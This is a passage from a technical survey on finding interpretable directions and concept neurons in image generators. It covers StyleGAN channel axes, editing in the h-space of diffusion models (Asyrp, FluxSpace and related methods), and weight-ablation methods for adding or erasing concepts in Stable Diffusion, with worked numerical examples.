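The scaling may also lead training to align attributes with the axes. If one channel draws grey hair, the generator can vary the amount of grey from face to face by changing one style parameter, whereas spreading grey hair across many channels would require coordinating many parameters that each affect other attributes too. This would explain why S has more meaningful axes than W, whose coordinates pass through a full matrix before they reach any channel. However, this explanation is inferred from the design, and the experiments above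 don't test it directly.

In small networks, the activation function influences which directions the activations align with. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained autoencoders with activation functions built to favour directions other than the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered around the favoured directions and did not align with the neurons' axes. In one network, a layer of 24 neurons had 48 favoured directions. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes functions that treat every direction alike, so that individual neurons have no special status.

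*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if the activations of two ReLU networks match up to an affine map at two neighbouring layers, the axes at the earlier layer must match one by one, apart from their order and scale. This holds for the axes the task uses, roughly those whose nonlinear effect reaches the next layer. These axes must match because ReLU leaves a kink in the network's response wherever a neuron crosses zero, and an affine map can't move or erase a kink. The theorem doesn't imply that the axes correspond to concepts people recognise, and an axis that is special to the network can still look like a meaningless mixture.

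Elhage and colleagues suggest one reason: a network may represent more features than it has neurons, so not every feature can have its own neuron.

Channels can still be reordered without changing the model's output, because an activation function treats them all alike and the weights can be reordered to match. In *StyleAlign*, Wu and colleagues compared two face models trained from different random starting weights, and only five channels with the same number affected the same region in both. When they fine-tuned a face model on painted portraits, 96 of its 260 local channels still affected the same region, and none switched to a different one. The random starting weights therefore largely determine which channel controls hair, and fine-tuning often preserves that assignment.

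In one exception, fine-tuning the model on upside-down faces caused the channel that had controlled smiling to control a receding hairline instead. The forehead now appeared where the mouth had been, so this channel's role was partly tied to a location in the image.

### Rotating a trained network

If the axes are special, rotating them should make neurons harder to interpret. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection*, the precursor to *GAN Dissection*, using AlexNet, an image classifier, trained to recognise types of scene. They counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer with an IoU above 0.04. Then they multiplied the activations f(x) by a random rotation Q and counted again.

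The rotated layer had 80% fewer matched concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The classifier's predictions stayed exactly the same because the researchers could undo the rotation before the next layer. If g stands for the remaining layers, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). Unlike the rotations that ReLU disrupts, this one comes after the activation function. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found significant drops in matched concepts in AlexNets trained on a different scene collection and on ImageNet.

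The result rules out the idea, suggested by an earlier study of classifiers, that concepts appear equally often in every direction. But it compares the axes only with random directions, so it doesn't show that the axes are the best directions available. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) searched image classifiers for better directions and found some off the axes that were more interpretable than single neurons.

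Other experiments also indicate that classifiers depend on their axes, but the results conflict on whether different networks learn the same ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied a random rotation inside a classifier and retrained the rest of the network to compensate. Retraining failed, and the error rose about as much as if the earlier layers had never been trained. The paper also found little similarity between the neurons of separately trained networks, whereas *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports evidence that such networks converge on similar neurons.

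These results make single neurons a reasonable place to start with generators, though classifiers and generators use their layers for different purposes. The nearest equivalent for generators is that S scores higher than W, since the two spaces contain the same information in different coordinates. But they also differ in size. A cleaner test would rotate S itself at random and recalculate the three scores, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

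### Images alone can't identify the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can find disentangled axes from unlabelled images alone without further assumptions. To see why, suppose a generator draws images from two independent standard normal numbers, z = (smile, age). A rotation Q gives new numbers z′ = Qz, each of which mixes smile and age. These are also independent and standard normal, because rotation doesn't change a standard normal distribution. A second generator that receives z′, undoes Q and then runs the first generator produces exactly the same distribution of images, so someone who sees only images can't tell which pair of numbers is the "true" one.

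The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent numbers with a probability density, including uniform ones, whose distribution a rotation would change. The proof builds the mixing function in stages:

1. Convert each number separately to a uniform one, using its cumulative distribution (call this step g).
2. Convert each uniform number to a standard normal one (step h).
3. Multiply by a rotation-like matrix A that has no zero entries, so that every output depends on every input.
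4. Undo the first two steps.

The result is f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). It has the same distribution as z, but changing any one entry of z changes all the entries of f(z). Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so any disentangled code has infinitely many fully entangled versions.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, another kind of image generator, with six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers could not reliably identify the well-disentangled models using any score they could calculate without labels.

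The theorem applies directly to a GAN's input space Z, where the codes follow a standard normal distribution, and it explains why the generated images alone can't single out the coordinates of Z. The StyleSpace results are consistent with the theorem because they rely on more than images. Wu and colleagues had the generator's weights and internal activations, and the generator's per-channel scaling is the kind of added assumption that the theorem requires. Methods such as SeFa, which need no labels, also depend on the weights.

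Matching channels to human concepts also requires an assumption, which people supplied in this case. Wu and colleagues used segmentation networks, attribute classifiers and their own inspection to find and name their channels. The generator's design can make an axis special, but establishing that the axis represents a smile requires comparison with labelled images or human judgement.

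## Finding editing directions in diffusion models

StyleGAN generates a whole face from a vector of 512 numbers, and adding another vector to it changes the face. A diffusion model has no such compact code. Its starting noise x_T is as large as the picture (196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image) or, in a latent diffusion model, as large as the compressed image. The network also runs many times, and many models take a prompt. *SCALEX* (2025) gives both as reasons why editing directions are harder to find than in GANs.

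The simplest approach is to change x_T, but *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) reports that optimising x_T to match a text description distorts the image or changes the wrong thing. The paper instead edits the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, called h-space, and much of the later work builds on it.

Diffusion models have one advantage over GANs for editing photographs: the deterministic DDIM sampler can run backwards, from a photograph to a noise x_T that reproduces it almost perfectly. Finding a GAN latent code for a photograph is harder, and the image it generates often looks different from the original.

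### Shifting the bottleneck activations

Without fresh noise, one DDIM step is

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ,

where

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ and Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ.

Pₜ is the model's current estimate of the finished image, and Dₜ puts back the right amount of noise for the next step. Both depend on the noise estimate ε_θ, but with opposite signs. If a researcher adds Δε to ε_θ during a short step that takes ᾱ from 0.25 to 0.2525, the Pₜ term changes by −0.8703Δε and the Dₜ term by +0.8646Δε, leaving only −0.0057Δε. Kwon and colleagues show that this remainder is always tiny when βₜ is small, and random noise added this way left their final image almost unchanged.

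Their solution was to use the altered estimate in the first term only:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε_θ(xₜ | Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε_θ(xₜ)).

Here ε_θ(xₜ | Δhₜ) is the network's noise estimate after the researcher adds Δhₜ to the bottleneck activations hₜ. Kwon and colleagues called the method Asyrp, for asymmetric reverse process. They apply the shift only early in sampling, from step T down to a step t_edit, and then let the model finish normally.

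To find a shift that adds a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that converts pictures and text into comparable vectors. Editing a face moves its CLIP vector, and training rewards shifts that move it in the same direction as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A second loss term penalises differences between the edited and original predictions. They trained a small network, fₜ, that takes hₜ and the step number as input and outputs the shift, instead of optimising each Δhₜ separately. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

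Kwon and colleagues also tried shifts in the other layers of the U-Net. Those in the first six layers hardly changed the image. The layers on either side of the bottleneck gave the desired edits but were difficult to tune, and later layers produced severe artifacts. They had expected the bottleneck to work best because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds directly into it.

The diffusion model's weights stay frozen, so Asyrp is a post-hoc method. The function fₜ can produce a different shift for every image and every step, so a successful edit doesn't show that h-space has one fixed direction for smiling.

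### Is there a fixed direction for a smile?

To test this, Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift that added a smile to one photograph, then applied it to others. The faces in those photographs also began to smile. When they optimised a shift of the noise estimate in the same way, it distorted the other faces. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same edits as the individual shifts.

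Doubling or halving Δhₜ also changed the strength of the smile gradually, and a negative multiple reduced it, although fₜ had never been trained to reduce smiling. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a face with both attributes. Random shifts of the same size as the smile shift left the faces realistic and changed them only slightly, so smiling depends on the direction of the shift, not just its size.

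Finally, they averaged the shift over the editing steps as well as over images, giving a single vector:

Δh_global = (1/Tₑ) Σₜ Δhₜᵐᵉᵃⁿ,

where Tₑ is the number of editing steps. For attributes common in the training photographs, the single vector worked about as well as the step-by-step shifts, apart from small differences in details such as hair. It was less reliable for edits that take the face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character. The distance between Δhₜ and the single vector also grew as sampling went on, so the consistency is approximate and best in the early steps.

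These are good results for a fixed direction, but Kwon and colleagues present most of them as example images and don't measure how much other attributes change. In their user study, 80 people instead compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp overall 95% of the time for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches and 63% for faces outside the training domain. Kwon and colleagues trained the DiffusionCLIP models for smiling and sad faces themselves because no official ones existed. Good edits can also come from a space that isn't linear.

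H-space was less regular in a model trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different latents, so the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn a shift. *RemEdit* (2026) argues more generally that a curved geometry explains the stability of h-space better than linearity does. The face experiments can't settle this, because a gently curved space is nearly flat over short distances.

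### Directions from samples, labels and derivatives

Asyrp needs a text description and some training for each edit. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas et al., 2023) removes both requirements. Its first method applies principal component analysis to h-space, much as GANSpace does in GANs, and finds directions that work across images.

The second looks for directions specific to one image. A small shift v of the bottleneck changes the noise estimate by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

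J = ∂ε_θ/∂hₜ.

The leading singular vectors of J are the shifts of length 1 that change the output most. Finding them is SeFa's calculation with the fixed weight matrix A replaced by J, which differs for each image and step. With a bottleneck of 8 × 8 positions and 512 channels and a 256 × 256 image as output, J has about 6.4 billion entries, too many to write out in practice. An iterative method can find the leading vectors from products with J, without the full matrix.

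The third method uses labels, which can come from annotated photographs or from a classifier applied to generated images. The direction is the average activation of images with an attribute minus the average for images without it. When this direction also changes another attribute, Haas and colleagues remove the overlap by projection, as InterFaceGAN does. Results were weaker for churches and bedrooms than for faces.

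Haas and colleagues also found that Asyrp's asymmetric formula isn't essential. When they used the shifted noise estimate in both terms and scaled up the shift, the edits looked very similar. This takes less computation, because Asyrp needs two noise estimates at every editing step, one with the shift and one without.

The result is consistent with the cancellation argument because the cancellation makes the effect small, not zero. Samplers also usually take longer steps than the one in the example, so less cancels. If one step takes ᾱ from 0.25 to 0.30, the two terms change by −0.9487Δε and +0.8367Δε. The remainder, −0.1120Δε, is about an eighth of what the asymmetric formula gives, and a larger shift can make up the difference. The changes also accumulate over many steps. Asyrp's success is therefore evidence about the bottleneck, not about Asyrp's special sampling rule.

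*Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) returns to SeFa's idea of computing directions from the weights alone. It uses the weights of the self-attention layers and needs no samples or training.

### Measuring the noisy image by its effect on h-space

Some changes to the noisy image xₜ may be meaningful, even though it isn't a good place for arbitrary edits. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses a pullback metric, a tool from Riemannian geometry, to find such changes. This metric measures a change in xₜ by how much it moves the bottleneck activations, rather than how much it changes the pixels.

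The calculation takes three steps:

1. For one noisy image, find the matrix of derivatives J = ∂hₜ/∂xₜ. A small change v in the image then moves the activations by Jv.
2. Define the new length of v as ‖Jv‖, so that its square is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ is the metric "pulled back" from h-space to the noisy image.
3. Find the changes that have ordinary length 1 and the greatest new length. They are the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ.

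In a simple example, an image has two pixels and the bottleneck has a single activation, h = 2x₁ + 2x₂. Brightening both pixels by 0.71 raises h by 2.83, while brightening one and darkening the other by 0.71 leaves h unchanged. Both changes have length 1 in ordinary pixel distance, but the pulled-back metric measures length by the change in h, so the first has length 2.83 and the second has length 0.

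Park and colleagues edit an image by moving xₜ along one of these eigenvectors at a chosen step and then sampling normally. Their Jacobian relates the noisy image to the bottleneck, while the one Haas and colleagues use relates the bottleneck to the output. Both Jacobians describe the network only near one image.

The method's reliance on local directions is also its main drawback. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, note that to get a direction for all images, Park and colleagues have to average the local ones, which fails for many interesting attributes. Stronger edits require a series of small moves and recalculating the derivatives along the way, which takes a lot of computation. As with SeFa, a person still has to work out what each direction does.

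### Learning many directions at once

Zhang and colleagues instead adapted Voynov and Babenko's method to h-space. They generate two images from the same noise, one of them with a shift in h-space, and the reconstructor has to identify the direction of the shift by comparing the two images.

With GANs, keeping the directions short was enough to keep the images realistic, but nobody knows how activations in h-space are distributed, so there is no obvious limit on the length of a shift. When Zhang and colleagues only penalised pixel changes in a model of handwritten digits, training turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, which the reconstructor could recognise easily. Adding a discriminator that compares shifted with unshifted images solved the problem.

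Training through a whole sampling run also takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, the algorithm first runs the sampler and stores only the noisy images, then recalculates one step at a time while passing the error backwards, so each step is computed twice.

Zhang and colleagues call their directions global because each numbered shift can apply to any image. But a small network computes the shift from hₜ, as in Asyrp, so each direction is strictly speaking a rule for producing vectors rather than one fixed vector. Their method needs no text and, unlike Asyrp, no separate network for each attribute.

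Dalva and Yanardag's *NoiseCLR* (2023) applies a contrastive objective like LatentCLR's to the changes each direction makes in the model's noise estimates. It works on text-to-image models and learns vectors that replace a prompt, so its search isn't confined to h-space.

Allada and Yanardag (2026) retested NoiseCLR in *RankT2I* and found some of its directions redundant. In one set of faces, the first three directions all seemed to add a green tie. They also note that a direction's effect depends on its strength and on the chosen steps, which makes the direction hard to name. However, they compared the first few directions from NoiseCLR's unranked list with edits that their own method had selected for variety. The green ties show that NoiseCLR's directions can overlap, but the comparison exaggerates how much less varied its edits are than RankT2I's.

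### Directions in text-conditioned models

With a text-to-image model, a researcher can leave the image side alone and add a vector to the prompt's embedding e, the output of the text encoder:

e′ = e + αd.

*ELROND* (2026) finds such vectors in Stable Diffusion XL and Flux-Schnell, a transformer model. For each concept, it generates 10,000 images, collects 10,000 gradients with respect to the embedding, and then extracts directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder. Because each vector applies to a particular word, a user can change one subject in a prompt with limited effect on another.

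SCALEX argues that directions in text embeddings mostly reflect language and reveal little about the image model's own latent structure. This is a reasonable objection to using them as explanations. If a vector from "man" to "old man" ages a face, the relation between the two phrases may come from the text encoder, and the image model may only have followed the new prompt.

The bottleneck can also be edited in text-conditioned U-Nets. Kwon and colleagues had left latent diffusion models to future work. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Asyrp's formula to a latent diffusion model to imitate a painter's overall style. They trained a small network on hundreds of the artist's works to produce the h-space shift. They always used the prompt "A painting", so the shift had to come from the pictures.

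To check that style is stable in h-space, Lee and colleagues plotted the activations for 500 works each by Van Gogh and Monet at several noise levels. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps close neighbours together as far as possible. The two painters' works formed separate clusters at every noise level. Such a map can show that the activations distinguish the painters, but not that a single straight direction leads from one to the other.

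GAN2Diff (2025), introduced in *GAN-based Transfer of Interpretable Directions for Disentangled Image Editing*, transfers directions from a GAN into a diffusion model. Dalva, Yesiltepe and Yanardag (2024), in *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere*, describe this kind of transfer in detail. They edit images with StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 before-and-after pairs (x, x′), then learn one vector d in the space of Stable Diffusion's text embeddings. The first part of the training objective is

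L_sem = 1 − cos(E(x′), d) + cos(E(x), d),

where E is CLIP's image encoder. It draws d towards the edited images and away from the originals. The second part rewards a large difference between the model's noise estimates for x′ and x when d takes the place of the prompt. Only d changes during training.

To edit a picture, they use d much as classifier-free guidance uses a prompt. To the usual noise estimate they add

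λ(ε_θ(xₜ, d) − ε_θ(xₜ, ∅)),

where ∅ is the empty prompt and λ sets the strength. The same vector works on new photographs, paintings and illustrations without further training. Dalva and colleagues conclude that d captures a fundamental semantic vector in the diffusion model's latent space. The transfer does show that they haven't merely memorised the training pairs. But d is an input, comparable to a new word that Stable Diffusion can follow, and CLIP and the GAN both helped to define it. Its success doesn't imply that the diffusion model organises faces in the way StyleGAN2 does.

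Some methods that resemble these change the weights. SliderSpace (2025) generates many images for a prompt, runs PCA on their CLIP features and trains a "slider" for each component. A slider is a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + λBA,

where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. SliderSpace alters the model, so it isn't post-hoc in the sense used here. Its components come from differences among generated images, which makes it a good way to explore what a model can draw. They don't show that the original weights contain a matching internal direction, since training could have created the control.

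In Allada and Yanardag's tests on Flux, SliderSpace's edits to cityscapes and ancient ruins mainly changed the colour tone. Their own method, RankT2I, uses a vision-language model to propose edits such as "at night" instead of using latent directions. An image editor tries the edits, and an algorithm chooses a varied set of those that work. This helps find out what an editor can do, even if the model is closed, but it provides no information about the activations.

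### Transformers without a bottleneck

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so researchers have had to look for other places to edit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues proposed an editing space called u-space for U-ViT, a transformer that replaces the U-Net, and reported that edits there can be adjusted and combined.

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2025), in *FluxSpace*, chose the outputs of the attention layers in FLUX.1-dev, where image and text tokens interact. For each layer and step they calculate three outputs: l(c) with the original prompt, l(cₑ) with a prompt for the edit, such as "eyeglasses", and l(∅) with no prompt. They then subtract from the edit output the part that runs along the no-prompt output,

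l′ = l(cₑ) − [l(cₑ)·l(∅) / ‖l(∅)‖²] l(∅),

and add the rest to the original:

l̂ = l(c) + λl′.

Suppose l(∅) = (3, 0), l(cₑ) = (4, 2) and l(c) = (3, 1). The part of l(cₑ) along l(∅) is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves l′ = (0, 2). With λ = 0.5, the layer's output becomes (3, 1) + 0.5 · (0, 2) = (3, 2). The subtraction is meant to remove what the layer would produce for this image anyway and keep what the edit prompt contributes. A mask then restricts the change to image tokens that respond strongly to the edit prompt. To change the overall style, FluxSpace also edits a summary vector of the prompt that scales and shifts the features entering each attention layer.

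Dalva and colleagues compared FluxSpace with four other editors. LEDITS++ and TurboEdit use latent diffusion models, and RF-Inversion and Sliders-FLUX use flow models. Sliders-FLUX is the only one of the four that trains adapters. The first two columns below are CLIP scores for adding eyeglasses, and the third is the average rating from 50 people, on a scale of 1 to 5, for making the edit while preserving the face:

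| Method | Match with edit text | Similarity to original | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.832 | 2.75 |
| Sliders-FLUX (trains adapters) | 0.288 | 0.836 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserved the original best but matched the edit text less closely than LEDITS++ and TurboEdit. A weaker edit preserves more of the original, so the two automatic scores are not enough to determine which method is better. They also came from only 60 images and two edits (eyeglasses and smiling). The ratings clearly favour FluxSpace.

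As evidence about the transformer's representation, these results are weaker than the Asyrp tests. FluxSpace recalculates l′ for every image, layer and step, using the edit prompt. Dalva and colleagues assume that attention outputs combine linearly, and the smooth effect of λ is consistent with that, but they did not test whether adding the eyeglasses vector from one face to another face works. Their results show that attention outputs are a good place to intervene, but not whether Flux has a fixed eyeglasses direction there.

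### When layout and detail are settled

Asyrp's editing intervals give a rough timetable. Kwon and colleagues measured how different the model's current estimate of the image, Pₜ, still looked from the final picture, using a learned perceptual distance called LPIPS. They stopped editing when the distance fell to 0.33, or lower for larger changes:

threshold = 0.33 − 0.33(1 − similarity),

where the similarity is between CLIP's vectors for the two descriptions. For "face" and "smiling face" it is 0.899, which gives a threshold of 0.30. For a photo and a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo it is 0.443, and the threshold is 0.15. Sampling runs from step 1,000 down to 0, so a lower number in the last column means a longer editing interval:

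| Model | Edit | CLIP similarity | Editing stops at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Smiling | 0.899 | 513 |
| Faces | Curly hair | 0.835 | 499 |
| Faces | Pixar style | 0.667 | 446 |
| Faces | Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 321 |
| Churches | Gothic | 0.912 | 371 |
| Churches | Factory | 0.702 | 301 |

Adding a smile therefore takes only about the first half of sampling. The noisy image is still hard to make out at that point. Under a common noise schedule, where β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the mixture at step 513 has the image at 26% of full strength and the noise at 96%. But the model's estimate of the finished image already has nearly all of that image's visible attributes.

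The last steps mostly add detail. For faces, Kwon and colleagues put random noise back into the sampling process from step 167 onwards, which made fine textures cleaner and hardly changed the content. If the late steps still determined where the eyes were or whether the mouth was open, the noise should have changed those features.

Later methods follow a similar schedule. *CASL* (2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder on h-space, edits from step 999 to step 500. ELROND collects its gradients only at the noisiest step, on the grounds that the model uses the prompt mostly at the beginning. Park and colleagues found that their local directions changed coarse structure early in sampling and finer structure later. In Flux, starting a FluxSpace edit at t = 1 changed the picture more, and preserved less of the original, than starting at t = 0.95, when the input is still 95% noise.

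An early edit also has more steps in which to act. When Kwon and colleagues shortened the editing interval, smiles became too weak, but the shorter interval also reduced the total shift. A fairer test would apply the same total shift at different steps. Even then, the result would show when the model still responds to a particular change, which may be later than when it would normally have determined that feature.

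A diffusion model's activations can change a great deal between sampling steps while the shift that adds a smile stays roughly the same. Asyrp's single smile vector therefore doesn't conflict with the following two papers. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) describes the semantic space as changing from step to step, and so averages images by bringing their whole sampling paths together. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the transfer of a direction from one noise level to another as something to test.

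The evidence for a coarse-to-fine order is strong, but it doesn't show when layout and objects each form. Most of the h-space experiments used aligned faces, where the layout hardly varies, and Kwon and colleagues report that Asyrp seldom changes objects at the edge of a picture. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) inserted the content of one image into another by combining their bottleneck activations (*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*), so h-space carries more than facial attributes. To find out when a model places a tree or a window, researchers would have to alter that object alone at different steps and measure where it still appears.

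## Tracing concepts to neurons in diffusion models

Bau and colleagues removed trees from generated churches by switching off 20 channels whose feature maps matched the trees. Researchers have mostly looked for similar neurons in diffusion models without this matching. They score parts of the network by how active they are for a prompt, or by how much they affect a measure such as how well the image fits the prompt. They then set the highest-scoring parts to zero. Different papers use "neuron" for anything from a single weight to a whole channel, so their counts often refer to different things.

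### Weights, hidden units and channels

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "concept neurons", which are single weights, the numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also removed single weights, but chose them partly by the activity of the layer's hidden units, the activations between its two weight matrices. Research on massive activations studies the channels of a diffusion transformer's residual stream. Hidden units and channels are neurons in the usual sense of one coordinate of a layer's activations, but single weights are not.

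The difference matters for what an ablation removes. Suppose a layer computes y = Wh, with

W = [[2, 1], [0.5, 3]] and h = (1, 2),

so that y = (4, 6.5). Setting the weight in the top right corner to zero gives (2, 6.5), which changes one output. Setting the second hidden unit to zero gives (2, 0.5), which changes both. Setting the first output channel to zero gives (0, 6.5), which discards everything the layer sent to that channel. In a residual stream, zeroing a channel also discards what all the earlier blocks added to it.

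Zeroing weights changes the model itself, so it affects every image and every sampling step. But researchers can restore the original values afterwards, and if they don't retrain the remaining weights, they can interpret the result much like an ablation.

### Removing weights to make a subject appear

Liu and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion to learn to draw a particular subject, such as a certain cat, from a handful of photographs. They measured success with a two-part loss L. The first part is the model's error in reconstructing noisy versions of the photographs when the prompt contains a made-up word for the subject. The second is its error on other images from the same category, included so that the model can still draw ordinary cats.

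They then looked for weights that lower this loss as they shrink towards zero. If a weight θ shrinks to αθ, with α slightly below 1, the loss changes by approximately

−(1 − α) · θ · ∂L/∂θ.

Shrinking the weight therefore lowers the loss whenever θ · ∂L/∂θ is positive, but this is reliable only for small changes. For example, if L = (θ − 2.5)² and θ = 3, the product is 3 × 1 = 3. Shrinking θ a little lowers the loss, but setting it to zero raises the loss from 0.25 to 6.25. To account for this, the method adds up the product over a series of shrinking values of θ. In practice, Liu and colleagues gave every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, trained the multipliers for 1,000 steps, and set to zero the weights whose multipliers had fallen below a cut-off.

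For a single subject, this removed about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers. Stable Diffusion could then draw the subject in new scenes, and the subject's outline appeared in the attention map for the made-up word.

Cones adds a subject, such as a particular cat, to Stable Diffusion by deleting some of the model's weights. In a GAN, by contrast, switching off the tree neurons makes trees disappear. Stable Diffusion had presumably never seen this cat, so the deleted weights can't have stored it. Training found which weights to delete so that a model that could already draw cats would draw this one, and the information about the subject lies in that choice of weights. Cones shows that changing a small share of the weights is enough to add a subject, but it doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge of cats.

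This reading also helps explain other results in the paper. When Liu and colleagues trained the chosen weights to new values instead of zeroing them, the images were about as good, whether each weight could take many values or only four. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter more than their exact values.

Liu and colleagues also produced a cat and a wooden pot in one image by zeroing the weights for both subjects together. In the layer they examined, the two sets shared only 2.4% of their weights, which they interpret as disentanglement. But this low overlap is weak evidence that the model treats the subjects separately, because small sets rarely overlap much. Two random sets that each cover 1.3% of a layer would share about 0.7% of their combined weights. When they searched for both subjects at once, the resulting set shared 53% of its weights with the combined one, so more than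 one set of deletions can probably produce both subjects.

### Removing weights to erase a style or an object

Chavhan and colleagues removed concepts the model had already learned, which gives more direct evidence of where it stores them. To find the weights for Van Gogh's style, they compared prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with plain ones such as "a cat", using the same starting noise.

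A feed-forward layer first computes its hidden units, h, and then multiplies them by a second matrix, W. The score of the weight that connects hidden unit j to output i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖,

where ‖hⱼ‖ measures the overall size of the unit's activations across all the prompts and image positions. The method zeroes a weight if its score for the Van Gogh prompts is in the top 2% for that output and is also higher than its score for the plain prompts. Since |Wᵢⱼ| is the same in both scores, the second condition only tests whether the hidden unit is more active when the prompt mentions Van Gogh.

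For example, suppose three hidden units feed one output through the weights 0.5, −2 and 0.1. Their activations have sizes 6, 1 and 8 with the Van Gogh prompts, and 4, 1.5 and 7 without. The scores are therefore 3, 2 and 0.8 with Van Gogh, and 2, 3 and 0.7 without. If only the top-scoring weight can qualify, the method removes the first weight. The second weight is larger in magnitude, but its hidden unit is less active for Van Gogh. The third unit is more active for Van Gogh, but its weight is too small to affect the output much.

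Chavhan and colleagues made this selection at each of about the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and removed every weight selected at any of them. The removed weights made up less than 3% of the weights in the matrices they searched and about 0.12% of the whole model.

They tested the removal of five painters' styles using prompts that gave a painting's title and the painter's name. The average CLIP score for the match between image and prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9. For ordinary captions, it fell only from 31.3 to 29.9, and FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9. The drop for the paintings may overstate the loss of style, since a change in the image's subject can also lower the score.

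The same method worked for ten kinds of object, including parachutes, churches and English springer spaniels. After each removal, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 1.8% of images and the other objects in 80.4%.

A reverse test makes the selection more convincing. When Chavhan and colleagues removed high-scoring weights whose hidden units were *less* active for Van Gogh prompts, the objects disappeared and Van Gogh's style remained. Random damage would be unlikely to produce both results, although the paper shows the reverse test only in example images.

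Other results suggest that the removed weights aren't exclusive to one concept. Erasing the English springer also erased a few related dog breeds. Removing the weights for "male" or "female" reversed the apparent gender of people in 35 professions 87% of the time, but sometimes removed the person.

The removed weights also don't contain everything the model knows about an object. Chavhan and colleagues used an algorithm to optimise prompts that would bring the erased objects back. These prompts succeeded in 34% of cases for parachutes and 22% for churches, but never for garbage trucks. Given a suitable input, the model could therefore still draw a parachute without the removed weights. Those weights seem to be important for how the model usually gets from the word to an image of the object.

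Chavhan and colleagues also infer that the model generates styles and objects early in sampling, because activations from the first 10 steps were enough to choose the weights. This fits the timing found in the editing experiments, but the weights stay at zero for all 50 steps, so the result shows that early activations identify useful weights, but not when those weights have their effect.

### Removing a handful of neurons

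A smaller test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave less tidy results. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, wanted to know whether switching off neurons could replace retraining. They defined a concept neuron as a parameter in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's text influences the image. To find these neurons, they had the model draw a concept and calculated how sensitive the CLIP match between the image and the concept's name was to each parameter. They kept those whose sensitivity G was unusually high:

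|G| > μ + 2σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities.

Deactivating the 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also changed unrelated images, such as one of a realistic man. Mansi and colleagues suggest that these neurons hold information about several concepts, which would make them polysemantic. Deactivating the 14 neurons for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. They conclude that these neurons contribute to drawing dogs, but that the information is spread across the whole network.

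The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The paper shows sample images but doesn't count how often the style or the dog remained, and it doesn't compare the result with deactivating random neurons. Unrelated images also got worse, so some of the loss of style could come from general damage. A painter's style may also be easier to disrupt than a dog, which remains recognisable even in a poor picture.

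The selection method could also explain why dogs still appear after deactivation. Sensitivity measures the effect of a very small change in a parameter, while deactivation is a large change. The 14 parameters to which the CLIP score is most sensitive therefore aren't necessarily the 14 most needed to generate dogs.

It is also unclear how much of the network the test removed. A cross-attention matrix in Stable Diffusion has hundreds of thousands of weights, and a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean would normally select thousands of them. Mansi and colleagues counted only 14 and 23, so their units were probably larger than single weights. They were possibly attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, since the paper also plots average sensitivities for each head. The count also depends on the cut-off. In one experiment, a cut-off of one standard deviation gave 34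 neurons, two gave 15, and three gave 7.

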